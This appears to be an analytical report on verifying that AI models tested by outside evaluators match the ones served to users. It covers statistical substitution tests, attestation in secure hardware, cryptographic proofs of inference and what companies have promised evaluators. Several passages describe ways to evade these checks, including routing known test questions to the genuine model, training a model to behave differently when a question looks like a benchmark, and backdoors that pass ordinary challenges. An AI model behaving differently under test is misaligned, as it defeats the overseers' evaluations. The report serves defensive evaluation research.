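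Terms of use also make covert testing harder. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, note that evaluators who deliberately provoke a model into misbehaving need a legal safe harbour, an agreement that the provider won't punish them for breaking its usual terms. An evaluator can't negotiate that agreement without revealing itself. If it tests covertly without one, the provider may close its accounts mid-test and would have a legitimate reason to do so.

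Even without a ban, dangerous questions can change how the provider treats the person asking. OpenAI already applies stricter limits to users it flags as high-risk. An anonymous evaluator who asks 50 questions about making pathogens may therefore spend the rest of the test on a more restricted service than most customers get. The evaluator would then see a real difference between accounts, even though the provider was not manipulating the evaluation.

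Filters can stop a capability test altogether. Anthropic screened requests to Claude Fable 5 for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. In the company's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests, but customers using the endpoint directly received a refusal unless they had switched on this fallback. Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions in its tests. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that on a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% and came second with the fallback, but scored 56% and came 94th when Vals AI counted refusals as failures.

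Neither figure measures what Fable 5 could do without its filters. Anthropic reports that the model scores about as well as the restricted Mythos 5 where the filters don't trigger, and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they do. To measure the model's full ability in biology, an evaluator has to identify itself and ask Anthropic for unfiltered access. It should stay anonymous if it wants to know what a stranger can get from the public product, because the filters are part of what it is testing.

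### Protecting secrets on both sides

Covert testing works around the company, whereas Bucknall and colleagues argue that evaluation arrangements should openly protect the evaluator's secrets as well as the company's. They describe a *mutual privacy problem*, in which each side requires something the other wants to keep private. The evaluator may need to know how the company built and trained the model, which competitors would also like to know. The company wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits and handling confidential material safely. The obvious way to get that assurance is to watch what the evaluator does, but this exposes the test questions.

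An evaluator using the provider's own endpoint usually has to trust the provider not to record the questions, because a promise of zero retention is hard to verify from outside. Leaked questions can spoil a benchmark. They may also help attackers, since a good test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack may contain sensitive details.

Bucknall and colleagues find that most proposals for secure evaluation protect only the company. One proposal would let auditors run many kinds of tests on a private model, but the company would have to read and approve their code first. They think this imbalance exists partly because the company can withdraw from a voluntary evaluation. They suggest a neutral intermediary that sees the whole evaluation and tells each side only what it needs to know. The company would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary.

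It is reasonable to object to evaluators keeping their questions secret, because evaluators make mistakes and outsiders can't find errors in questions they can't read. A private benchmark may also favour the evaluator's paying clients. Bucknall and colleagues answer that an independent body could accredit evaluators, and that only tests with sensitive content need strict secrecy. Truong and colleagues propose keeping the questions private while publishing what the test measures, how the evaluator scores it and the evidence that it works. The College Board does this with the SAT, the American university admissions test. Publishing the design shows AI providers which subjects to prepare for, but it also lets outsiders check the evaluator's methods and evidence.

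Another objection is that companies know their own models best and can help evaluators get more out of them. Anthropic made this point after the organisation now called METR tested one of its models. Anthropic's researchers realised when they read the final report that they could have helped METR find concerning behaviour if they had known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the company could give evaluators more access and information without seeing their tests, even if evaluators then spend time rediscovering what the company already knows. The objection is serious for dangerous capabilities, because a poorly conducted test may make a model look safer than it is. The evaluator could run its hidden questions first, then show the company some of them and ask for help with a second round. The company could then improve the second result, but it could not change the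 first unnoticed because those answers would already be on record.

Evaluator privacy also conflicts with the monitoring that providers use against misuse. If a company promised never to inspect requests from certain accounts, criminals would want those accounts. The company could reduce this risk by verifying evaluators' identities first, but it would then know which requests belonged to the evaluation.

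## Checking that the tested model is the one users get

An evaluator that has to test under its own name can still check whether other people get the same system. It needs to compare the evaluated endpoint's answers with answers from another source, because the endpoint's answers alone can't reveal manipulation. What the comparison can establish depends on that source.

### What to compare the answers with

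If the developer has published the model's weights, the evaluator can run a copy on computers it owns or rents and compare the results with the endpoint's. The provider can't alter that copy.

A second source of evidence shows how the system serves ordinary users. It could be an account that the provider can't link to the evaluator, or records that customers donate. It directly addresses endpoint manipulation by showing whether the evaluator and the public get the same service, but it doesn't reveal which weights are behind the endpoint.

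An evaluator can also compare the provider's answers with correct answers it already has, as Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proposed in a 2025 paper on yes/no classifiers. Suppose it has private records showing which past loan applicants repaid. If competent models misjudge about 15% of these people and the provider's answers are wrong for 25%, the provider may have approved extra applicants to look fair. The method detects only fairly large changes. Two altered answers in 400 would move the error rate by at most half a percentage point, well within the normal variation among models that haven't been altered. It is also hard to apply to a chatbot's safety, because nobody knows in advance how often a particular model should be expected to fulfil harmful requests.

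### Comparing two collections of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) describes a statistical test of whether the same system could have produced two collections of text. The evaluator sends about 25 prompts to the endpoint and to a reference, with the same settings, and collects 10 answers to each prompt from each side. A language model rarely gives the same answer twice, but about 250 answers per side are enough to allow for this variation.

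The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same character or token. Let A be the average similarity between two reference answers, B the average between two endpoint answers, and C the average between one of each. The distance between the collections is

D = A + B − 2C.

If the same system wrote all the answers, the three averages are about equal and D is close to zero. If answers match at an average of 12 positions within each collection but only 9 across the two, D is 6.

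To find out whether chance could explain a distance that large, the evaluator can shuffle all the answers, split them into two random groups and calculate D again. After a thousand shuffles, the evaluator rejects the claim that the systems are the same if the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones. An endpoint identical to the reference will fail this test about one time in twenty.

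The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference. Gao and colleagues report a median power of 77.4% at about 10 answers per prompt, in simulations where the altered models stored their weights at lower precision or added a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written).

Those simulations compared tokens, but endpoints often return only plain text, and comparing characters is harder. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the character test always detected a version stored at 4-bit precision but detected an 8-bit version only 7% of the time. It always detected a swap for another company's model, but detected a swap for a different Llama only about 75% of the time. A provider trying to save money would probably switch to a smaller model from the same family, which is among the harder swaps to detect.

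Gao and colleagues applied the test, which cost less than a dollar each time, to 31 commercial endpoints in the summer of 2024. Nine companies ran the endpoints, each offering one or more of four Llama models. To avoid penalizing hosts for using slightly lower precision, they compared every endpoint with Meta's weights at two precisions and flagged it only if it differed from both. They flagged 11. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

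One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses his role and says that no provider saw the results before publication. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, since companies have replaced the models it tested and probably much of the software that served them.

### A survey from October 2026

In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) identified models from one-word answers to requests such as "Name a poet". Many models give the same popular answers, but each also repeats some unusual ones. Parikh recorded how often each of 94 models gave each answer, then calculated which model would have been most likely to produce a new set of answers. With forty answers, this method identified the right model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% for guessing.

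Parikh then ran a $7.20 survey of 96 endpoints for 13 open-weight models through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to competing hosting companies. Ninety-two of the endpoints answered most like the model they were supposed to serve.

The drop from 11 of 31 endpoints to 4 of 96 doesn't show that the share of bad endpoints has fallen, because the two tests measured different things. Gao and colleagues looked for any detectable departure from Meta's weights, whereas Parikh asked which of 94 models each endpoint most closely matched. A slightly damaged Llama would still match Llama best, so Parikh's test wouldn't flag it. Parikh also compared each endpoint with other hosts of the same model and found that 22 of the 96 differed. That 23% is more comparable to the 35% (11 of 31) found in 2024, but the models and companies had changed, and a comparison between hosts can miss a fault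 they share.

Parikh's attempts to explain the four mismatches show how much work follows an alarm:

- An endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick answered like Gemma 4, a Google model, and in two of three attempts gave its name as Gemma 4. OpenRouter also billed it for 20, 43 and 24 input tokens on three test messages. Other hosts' bills for Gemma 4 had exactly those counts, while Maverick's were 15, 40 and 21.
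- An endpoint sold as Kimi K2.5 answered like its predecessor, Kimi K2. So did other hosts' K2.5 when Parikh turned its reasoning off, so the cause was probably a setting.
- An endpoint sold as DeepSeek V4 Flash came closest to one company's model in one run and another's in the next. Parikh could not establish what it was serving.
- The endpoint for Mistral Small 3.2 belonged to Mistral itself. In two of three runs it answered most like a newer Mistral model, but a short hidden instruction could also explain the difference. This case is unresolved too.

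Three kinds of evidence support the Maverick finding, but it is still disputed. The provider told Parikh that the endpoint served Meta's official release, but didn't address the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced those counts from its own records. Five days later, the endpoint was no longer listed.

### Providers that mix models or recognise the test

A provider can save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this dilution, as opposed to substitution, which affects every request. Dilution is much harder to detect with a test that compares averages. If a fraction ε of the answers comes from the cheaper model, the distance D that Gao and colleagues use is ε² times its value under full substitution, so replacing one answer in ten leaves only 1% of that value.

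*API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual odd answers instead. The evaluator runs its own copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising each returned answer would be if that model had written it. An unfamiliar temperature setting, which controls how random the answers are, makes the whole batch more or less surprising, so the evaluator first adjusts for the batch's overall level. It then counts the answers whose surprise is still more than three standard deviations above the level expected from that model.

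The evaluator sets the limit on odd answers by repeating the procedure on its own copy of the model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and taking the most lenient threshold. On 26 endpoints considered honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When 10% of 200 requests were diverted to the main substitute, the chance of detection ranged from 33% to 100%, depending on the model and the length of the answers. In the short-answer trials, adapted versions of Gao and colleagues' test and a rank-based rival detected none of the endpoints that diverted some requests, once they were calibrated not to flag the same honest configurations.

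At 5% dilution, the chance of detection fell to between 9% and 95%. *API-TAIL* also missed one substitute entirely at 10% dilution, even with 400 requests. That substitute was the previous version of the same model, from the developer's own platform. A provider trying to pass a fairness test may need to alter only 0.5% of the answers, and it can choose which ones.

According to Parikh, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, a 2025 paper by Cai, Shi and colleagues, argues that software checks alone can't reliably detect model substitution, and proposes secure hardware in the provider's machines instead. This seems right when the provider recognises the check. For instance, it can send a published list of identification questions to the model it claims to offer and everything else to another. Parikh suggests keeping some questions secret and changing them regularly. Random sets of 40 questions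 identified models 89% to 94% of the time, so new questions might work about as well as the published ones, but Parikh hasn't tested this defence.

*Trust from afar*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, measures how much the choice of challenge, the text sent to check a model's identity, affects whether a tester can detect an altered model. Its experiments use GPT-2, a small and old OpenAI model, and several altered versions. Detection depended mainly on the kind of challenge and less on the alteration. A single challenge of mixed content exposed a responder that switched models to pass challenges made of repeated tokens. A model with a backdoor, which misbehaves only when it sees a particular trigger, passed every ordinary kind of challenge, but one challenge designed around the trigger revealed it.

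GPT-2 is far simpler than a current commercial system, so the number of questions needed may differ. Finding the backdoor also required a good idea of what the trigger might be. An evaluator should check the model's identity with the same kind of questions used to test its safety. If the verdict depends on 500 harmful requests, the evaluator should compare how the two sources answer requests of that kind, because the provider may treat harmful requests differently from "Name a poet". Even then, *Trust from afar* concludes that no statistical test alone can rule out switching.

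### When the second source doesn't match exactly

Comparing a user's experience with the evaluator's is harder when the two interfaces take different information. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, by Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, gives the example of a recruitment tool whose interface for auditors might have a field for gender, while applicants upload only a résumé. An evaluator could guess gender from first names. The researchers' simple rule based on a name's last letter was right for 94.2% of the French names they used.

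The evaluator first questions the audit interface and records the answers. It then collects public-side observations for some of the same kinds of cases and uses the name rule to work out what the audit interface should have answered. Finally, it counts the mismatches. It gives one verdict on whether the system is fair and another on whether the provider's interfaces agree, because a company can discriminate openly or conceal a change that it didn't need to pass.

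Even an honest provider will cause some mismatches, because the name rule is wrong 5.8% of the time. In 127 cross-checks, the number of honest mismatches follows a binomial distribution with a mean of about 7. If the evaluator accuses the provider only when there are 13 or more mismatches, an honest provider has about a 3% chance of being accused. With a threshold of 12, the chance would be nearly 7%, above the usual limit of 5%.

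If the provider has altered a share a of the checked answers, and the rule is right with probability r, the chance of a mismatch on each check rises to

a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r).

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tried this on their simulated income model, where the provider had to reverse about 32% of the women's unfavourable answers to pass. With a limit of 750 questions in total, they report a 70% chance of detection when 127 were cross-checks, and 100% when about 340 were. Each cross-check leaves one fewer question for measuring fairness, so more cross-checks make the fairness estimate less precise.

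An evaluator should work from the share of its own cross-checks that manipulation would affect, rather than treat 127 as a safe rule of thumb. If 32% of the checked answers had been altered, the formula would give about 43 mismatches and near-certain detection. A 70% chance of detection corresponds to altering only about 6% of them. The gap between 32% and 6% probably arises in part because the 32% refers to women with unfavourable answers, who are only some of the people checked. The next table applies the formula to 127 cross-checks, with a threshold of 13 mismatches for the imperfect rule and one for a perfect rule.

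| Share of checked answers altered | Detected, rule right 94.2% of the time | Detected, rule always right |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 3% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 47% |
| 2% | 16% | 92% |
| 6% | 66% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 94% | over 99.9% |

An imperfect second source can catch a provider that has to change its system a lot to pass, as in the simulation, where the system was far from compliant, but it is nearly useless when the system is just short of passing. For small changes, matching the sources more closely helps far more than modestly increasing the number of checks.

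The evaluator must also find out for itself how often mismatches occur without manipulation. Suppose the provider has altered a fifth of the checked answers, which should produce about 30 mismatches instead of 7. If the evaluator believes provider documentation saying that the two interfaces normally disagree 23% of the time, it will expect about 30 mismatches anyway. Extra checks don't help, because the expected number of mismatches grows along with the actual number. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a provider that can influence the expected mismatch rate in this way can always hide its manipulation, and they recommend calibrating from outside sources such as a national census.

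Even when a company serves everyone the same chatbot, two accounts can get different answers to the same question, largely because the answers are partly random. An evaluator can estimate how often this happens by sending the same questions from two ordinary accounts that have no visible connection to each other or to the evaluator. If the model refuses one account but not the other on 4% of questions, the same rate of mismatch between the declared account and an ordinary one is unremarkable.

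### Reading a mismatch

Two hosts can serve the same model and still produce measurably different text. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of hosted open-weight models, lists some reasons: companies lower the precision of the weights, add safety filters, rewrite prompts, change default settings, or route requests to related versions. According to Parikh, the test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* could distinguish between hosts offering the same model in 14 of 15 pairs.

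The load on a server can also change its answers, because some software calculates slightly different numbers depending on how many requests it processes together. Parikh cites an experiment in which Qwen3 235B, set to always choose the most likely token, gave 80 different answers in 1,000 attempts at the same prompt. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found from live measurements that the set of hosts with good enough quality varied by task and over time.

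Some of the worst false alarms occur when the provider adds a hidden system prompt. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *AgentProv* that such a prompt can distort the text so much that a test wrongly indicates the company has swapped the model. Parikh reports their finding that, with such a prompt in place, Gao and colleagues' test rejected models that had not been swapped 67% of the time, and the rank-based test did so 53% of the time. Wang and colleagues instead compare which tools a model calls, because this depends less on the surrounding instructions.

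An alarm about model substitution can reveal a difference the evaluator is looking for, even when the weights are the same. If the declared account gets a hidden instruction to refuse more and ordinary accounts don't, the company hasn't substituted the model, but the evaluator has still tested a system that users don't get.

Even a good test can produce more false alarms than correct ones when substitution is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 endpoints serve the wrong model, and a test has 77% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. It will flag about 15 of the 20, along with 49 endpoints that serve the right model, so only about a quarter of the flagged endpoints will be serving the wrong one. An evaluator should treat a first alarm as a reason to collect more evidence.

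Parikh's follow-up work suggests four ways to investigate a difference. Repeating the test on another day shows whether the difference lasts. Sending the evaluator's own system prompt may replace one that the provider adds by default, as it apparently did for Kimi K2.5. Billed token counts can reveal added text or a different model's tokenizer. Turning reasoning on or off rules out another common cause.

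To test for special treatment, the evaluator can also send matched questions from declared and ordinary accounts within the same hour, in random order, and repeat this over several weeks. Server load and updates should then affect both sets about equally. If the model refuses harmful requests from the declared account more often week after week, timing is unlikely to explain the difference.

A provider may treat the evaluator's account differently for reasons other than a deliberate scheme. It may be testing a new version on a random group of accounts, or applying its misuse rules to anyone who asks dangerous questions. The evaluator can report the difference and ask the provider to explain it, but only internal records are likely to show why somebody made the change.

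### Closed models with no reference copy

Some of these methods work without access to the weights. Gao and colleagues' method requires only two sets of answers, so an evaluator can compare its declared account with an anonymous one, or this month's answers with last month's. Parikh's profiles include many closed models, and the favourite answers of 14 models changed little over periods of weeks to three months. For a change in safety behaviour, the simplest check is often to compare the two accounts' refusal rates.

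But the reference then also comes from the provider. Fang and colleagues likewise recorded their reference fingerprints from companies' existing endpoints. A match shows that two services behave alike, but it doesn't show that either is running the model described in the company's published safety report, because the evaluator has never had an authenticated copy of that model. If the provider swapped the model before the evaluator took its first sample, the evaluator will judge everything later against the altered version.

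*API-TAIL* can't be used on closed models, because it needs the weights to calculate how surprising an answer is. Closed models also usually have no group of independent hosts to compare, as there was for Maverick. Bills give only partial information about hidden text. For the question "What is today's date?", OpenRouter billed 1,247 input tokens for xAI's Grok 4.7 and only 12 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, so somebody was adding a long passage that Parikh couldn't read. Yet GPT-5 and four other models gave the correct date although their bills showed no added text. OpenRouter carried these requests, so it could have added some of the information itself.

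An evaluator of an unreleased closed model can save its questions and the model's answers, then repeat the test on the day the product goes on sale, but similar results wouldn't prove that the weights are the same. If the evaluator tested the model with the safety filters off, customers may never have access to a comparable version. The evaluator must then rely on the provider's claim that the product is the tested model with filters added, unless it can inspect the machines that serve both.

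## Running the evaluation where the provider cannot interfere

An evaluator who can't inspect the provider's machines can arrange the test so that tampering is impossible or likely to be detected. The evaluator can run the model's weights on its own computers. Or the two sides can put the model and the questions into a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator can't read, or alter without being noticed. Or the provider can keep running the model itself and supply a cryptographic proof that a particular set of weights produced each answer.

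| Arrangement | Who must trust whom | Who learns the weights | Who learns the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator runs the weights | The provider trusts the evaluator to guard the weights, and the evaluator trusts the provider to hand over the right ones | Both | Evaluator |
| Trusted execution environment | Both trust the maker of the hardware | Provider | Evaluator, and any regulator that approves the test |
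| Cryptographic proof | The evaluator trusts the provider not to misuse the questions, but not to run the right model | Provider | Both |

### Handing over the weights

An evaluator with its own copy of the model can ask it anything without the provider seeing, filtering or rerouting the questions. The evaluator can also study the inside of the model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes tests that measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input or the weights. These tests may expose a hidden trigger.

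The company takes most of the risk, because its weights could be stolen. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up about 200 gigabytes, so a thief could carry it on a portable drive. Tlaie and Farrell count nation states among the likely attackers, and few evaluators can defend against those. Tlaie and Farrell would prefer on-site evaluations, but call this "currently unfeasible". An evaluator embedded in the company can work without the weights being moved, but depends on equipment that the company controls.

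The evaluator can't be sure that the weights it received are the ones that serve customers, because a company could hand over a more cautious version. The evaluator could compare its copy's answers statistically with those from an ordinary account, but this would miss small differences. It also needs the right software around the weights, because a model can do badly without it, as GPT-6 Astra's results with two harnesses show.

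### Sealing the model and the test in one machine

A trusted execution environment encrypts its memory with keys that the machine's operator never has. It can also produce an attestation, a hardware-signed statement of exactly which program and data it is running. The signature traces back to the manufacturer, so a remote user can check it before sending anything secret.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this hardware to let a provider and an evaluator who don't trust each other run a test together. Their protocol works as follows:

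1. The evaluator and a regulator agree on the test program and the questions. If the model is too large for the secure machine, the provider first loads it into a sealed environment that produces a smaller version by storing the weights at lower precision. The hardware signs a statement linking the hash (a short fingerprint) of the original to the hash of the smaller version.
2. A fresh sealed environment starts and creates a public key and a secret key. The hardware signs a statement containing the public key and a fingerprint of the software that started. Both sides compare this with the published software. The provider then sends the model, and the evaluator sends the test program and questions, encrypted so that only this environment can open them.
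3. The test program runs against the model in a sandbox, which stops either side's code from interfering with the rest of the environment. Only one overall result comes out.
4. The hardware signs a statement tying that result to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. The environment publishes the statement in a public log.
5. Later, a customer connects to another sealed environment, which fetches the statements from the log. When the provider loads its model, the environment compares the hash with that of the tested model and stops if they differ. Each answer then comes with a signed statement linking the question, the answer, the model and the test result.

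The fifth step addresses endpoint manipulation, because a provider that tests one model and serves another can't obtain the signed statement for the one it serves.

Releasing only one overall result protects the weights, because a test program that could output anything might copy them out, but it also prevents the evaluator from reading the model's answers. On a test of 500 harmful requests, the evaluator would learn that the model fulfilled 5% of them without seeing which 25, or whether the scoring program had mistaken some refusals for help. The two sides could agree in advance to release a small random sample of answers, chosen by the program inside.

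### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology, which at the time ran only on ordinary processors. They tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, with its weights stored at 4 bits, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic responses.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | General-knowledge score |
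|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Unsealed, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Unsealed, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| Unsealed GPU, weights at 16 bits | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The sealed version therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give 21.7 in their introduction and conclusion, but their evaluation section shows that this figure compares the cost of unsealed processors with that of the GPU. Sealing multiplied the cost by only 2.2, mainly because it required renting a larger machine. The rest of the increase came from doing without a GPU. At these speeds, 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the GPU.

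The lower general-knowledge score probably comes mostly from the reduced precision, since the unsealed 4-bit versions scored about the same as the sealed one. The difference would matter if the evaluator tested the small version and customers used the full one. The signed statement from the first step proves that the small version came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. On the toxicity benchmark, their results were close, with toxic responses in 2.4% and 2.6% of cases.

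### Confidential GPUs

A sealed environment can now span several GPUs with little loss of speed. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran large models on up to eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, with the protection on and then off. A model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its speed on four GPUs and 3% on eight. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues had noted that a sealed environment couldn't yet span several GPUs, and estimated that suitable GPUs might reduce the overhead to about five times the normal cost.

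Those figures require well-tuned software. On a single GPU, a standard serving program lost 34% to 39%, because the protection forced the GPU to wait after each step while the processor read the latest token. After Asad and Grunseid moved the token reading into the background, the loss in a comparable test was under 1%.

The loss of speed is also greater when answers are short. On eight GPUs, it was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens but 1.1% for answers of 2,048, because much of the extra work happens while the model processes the question. A test that produces mostly short refusals would therefore be slowed more than most. Even so, a 14.4% loss would raise the $0.12 in the Cambridge comparison only to about $0.14. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, measured speed on a single machine and did not check whether the protection holds. Spreading a model over several machines is harder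 because the protection blocks the fastest way of moving data between them.

Confidential computing slows older hardware more. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) measured two models on one H100, the previous generation of Nvidia GPU. The wait for the first token grew by 22% and 28%, and total output fell by about 15% and 17%. The paper reports these falls in output as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the slower speed.

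The technology is already in commercial use. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model's endpoint inside a sealed virtual machine. Azure publishes a list of the versions of the model, serving software and hidden instructions it has approved, and outsiders can check the attestation against it. Sealing a test therefore no longer adds much to an evaluator's computing costs. The provider still has to agree to the test, and somebody has to adapt the provider's serving software to run inside the sealed machine.

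### Proving each answer

To prove that it used the right weights, a provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. It then supplies a proof with each answer. Anyone with the commitment, the question and the answer can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker. Wang (2026) presents one such system in *NanoZK* but acknowledges that the provider still reads the questions.

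Until recently, these proofs took far too long. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a much faster prototype built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 for the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads.

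Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the same model normally, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. That is too slow for every customer request but practical for an evaluation, since proving 500 requests of 1,024 tokens each would take one GPU about 78 minutes.

The provider wouldn't have to prove every public answer either. Suppose customers demanded proofs for one answer in a thousand, chosen at random after the answers arrived. By the same measure, this would add about 7% to the provider's GPU time. If the provider had altered 5,000 answers, it would have a 99.3% chance of having to prove at least one of them.

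FlashProve can't yet support such a scheme. It proves what a version of the model using whole-number arithmetic would answer, but ordinary services use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can change the next token. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number version's first choice at every position. An honest provider would therefore fail an exact check unless it served the whole-number version to everyone. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) says that the prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, which rules out most long programming and hacking tasks.

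Proofs also differ in how much of an answer they cover. In its main benchmark, FlashProve checked only one generated token per request, though an optional setting checks the whole reply against a looser standard. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system that proves every token, including the random choices, which depend on a number the provider can't pick. Without that restriction, a provider could run the genuine model several times and return the safest answer. If the model fulfils 5% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, two attempts would reduce the apparent rate to 0.25%.

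Solberg estimates that proving a 4,096-token request to a model with 32 billion parameters costs 6.4 cents, so proving 500 would cost $32. But the proofs reveal some information about the calculation, and about 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak secret weights. Solberg therefore intends the current system for models whose weights are already public.

Checking only part of the calculation is faster. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), committing to a whole calculation took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds to prove one with an older system. However, each proof has to include some of the weights.

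*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) also checks samples, but it hides the weights and allows for ordinary rounding errors, so the provider wouldn't have to change how it serves the model. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every response and still pass. The method is meant to catch a provider that sends whole requests to a cheaper model, but it could miss one that rewrites the dangerous third of an answer. Reducing the tolerance to 10% makes proving take about 6.6 times as much computation.

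Anthropic lists evaluators among the possible users of FlashProve, since they could use it to confirm that the model they tested is the one on sale. Neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

### What a valid attestation leaves open

An attestation covers only what runs inside the sealed environment. A provider could run the tested model there but have an ordinary server outside it add an instruction to each customer's question and replace some of the answers. The attestation for the model would be genuine, but customers would be using a different system from the one the evaluator tested.

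In Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, customers encrypt their questions so that only the sealed environment can read them. A provider that wants to filter requests or add instructions must do so inside that environment, where the attestation can cover these changes. The provider's staff could also no longer read traffic for signs of misuse, unless their monitoring software ran inside too.

Tools are harder to include because a model that searches the web depends on a search engine outside the sealed environment, and the provider could give the evaluator's account a better one. Cryptographic proofs have the same limitation. Song's method covers hidden instructions, but not whether a tool returned true information. A separate model used as a filter would also need its own commitment.

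Sealing also can't prevent a company from training its model to behave differently under test. If the model is trained to refuse whenever a question resembles a benchmark, it has the same hash in the test and in ordinary use, so every signature will be valid. A sealed environment might help an evaluator look for this behaviour, because the test program could examine the model's internal activity as well as its answers. Tlaie and Farrell call this *de facto white-box* access, meaning evaluators can run their own analyses on the system without copying the parameters. The provider would have to let a more powerful test program run near its weights, and the evaluator would still need some idea what to look for.

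Any update to the weights, even a harmless one, changes the hash, so the provider can't pass off an old result as applying to the new version. But somebody has to test that version. If a company updates its model every month and an evaluation takes six weeks, customers will never have a result for the version they are using. The hash protects only customers whose software checks it, so a company could run a sealed service for a few cautious customers and an ordinary one for everybody else.

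The hardware can also have flaws. Schnabl and colleagues cite research in which attackers broke into sealed environments by sending malicious interrupts or by tricking the processor into using the same memory under two addresses. Because an attestation identifies the software the environment started from, users can reject versions with known weaknesses, but this doesn't protect them from weaknesses that nobody has reported.

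Physical attacks are a particular concern when the provider owns the machines, because it could open one in its own data centre and work on it for weeks. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that Nvidia's guarantee for the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a trend towards giving up resistance to such attacks in exchange for speed. Running the test in a building that neither the provider nor the evaluator controls would be safer.

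Song also objects that attestation moves trust to the chip maker, whose signing keys and firmware could be compromised, and that the GPU-based schemes don't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several makers, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. This makes a false result harder to produce, but any one compromised machine could leak the weights or the questions.

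## What companies have promised outside evaluators

An evaluator can use a sealed machine or a cryptographic proof only if the provider agrees to supply it, and AI companies have so far admitted outside evaluators voluntarily. In 2023 the companies promised little more than some external testing before release. By October 2026, Anthropic had given six outside researchers company computers and office space. The table compares the main promises on the points that matter most to people who rely on results from a company's endpoint.

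| Promise | Who controls the endpoint? | Who knows when testing occurs? | Who may publish? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House (2023) and Seoul (2024) commitments | Company | Company, which arranges the tests | Left open | No penalty |
| Agreements with the UK and US institutes | Company | Company before release, not necessarily afterwards | Institutes have published some results | No announced penalty |
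| Anthropic's terms for METR (October 2026) | Anthropic, though METR can inspect internal systems | Anthropic | METR, after limited redactions | METR may publicly dispute redactions |
| OpenAI's terms for four evaluators (November 2026) | OpenAI | OpenAI | Evaluators, within limits that differ for each | No announced penalty |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Company | Company | Left open, but the board receives reports | No penalty |

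### Early commitments and government testing

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, told the White House that independent experts would do some of the pre-release testing of their models. At a May 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish plans for managing severe risks and to consider outside evaluations where appropriate. Neither set of commitments gave any particular evaluator the right to test a model or publish the result. In a statement on the 2025 AI summit in Paris, Anthropic welcomed the companies' safety plans but argued that governments need to enforce their transparency.

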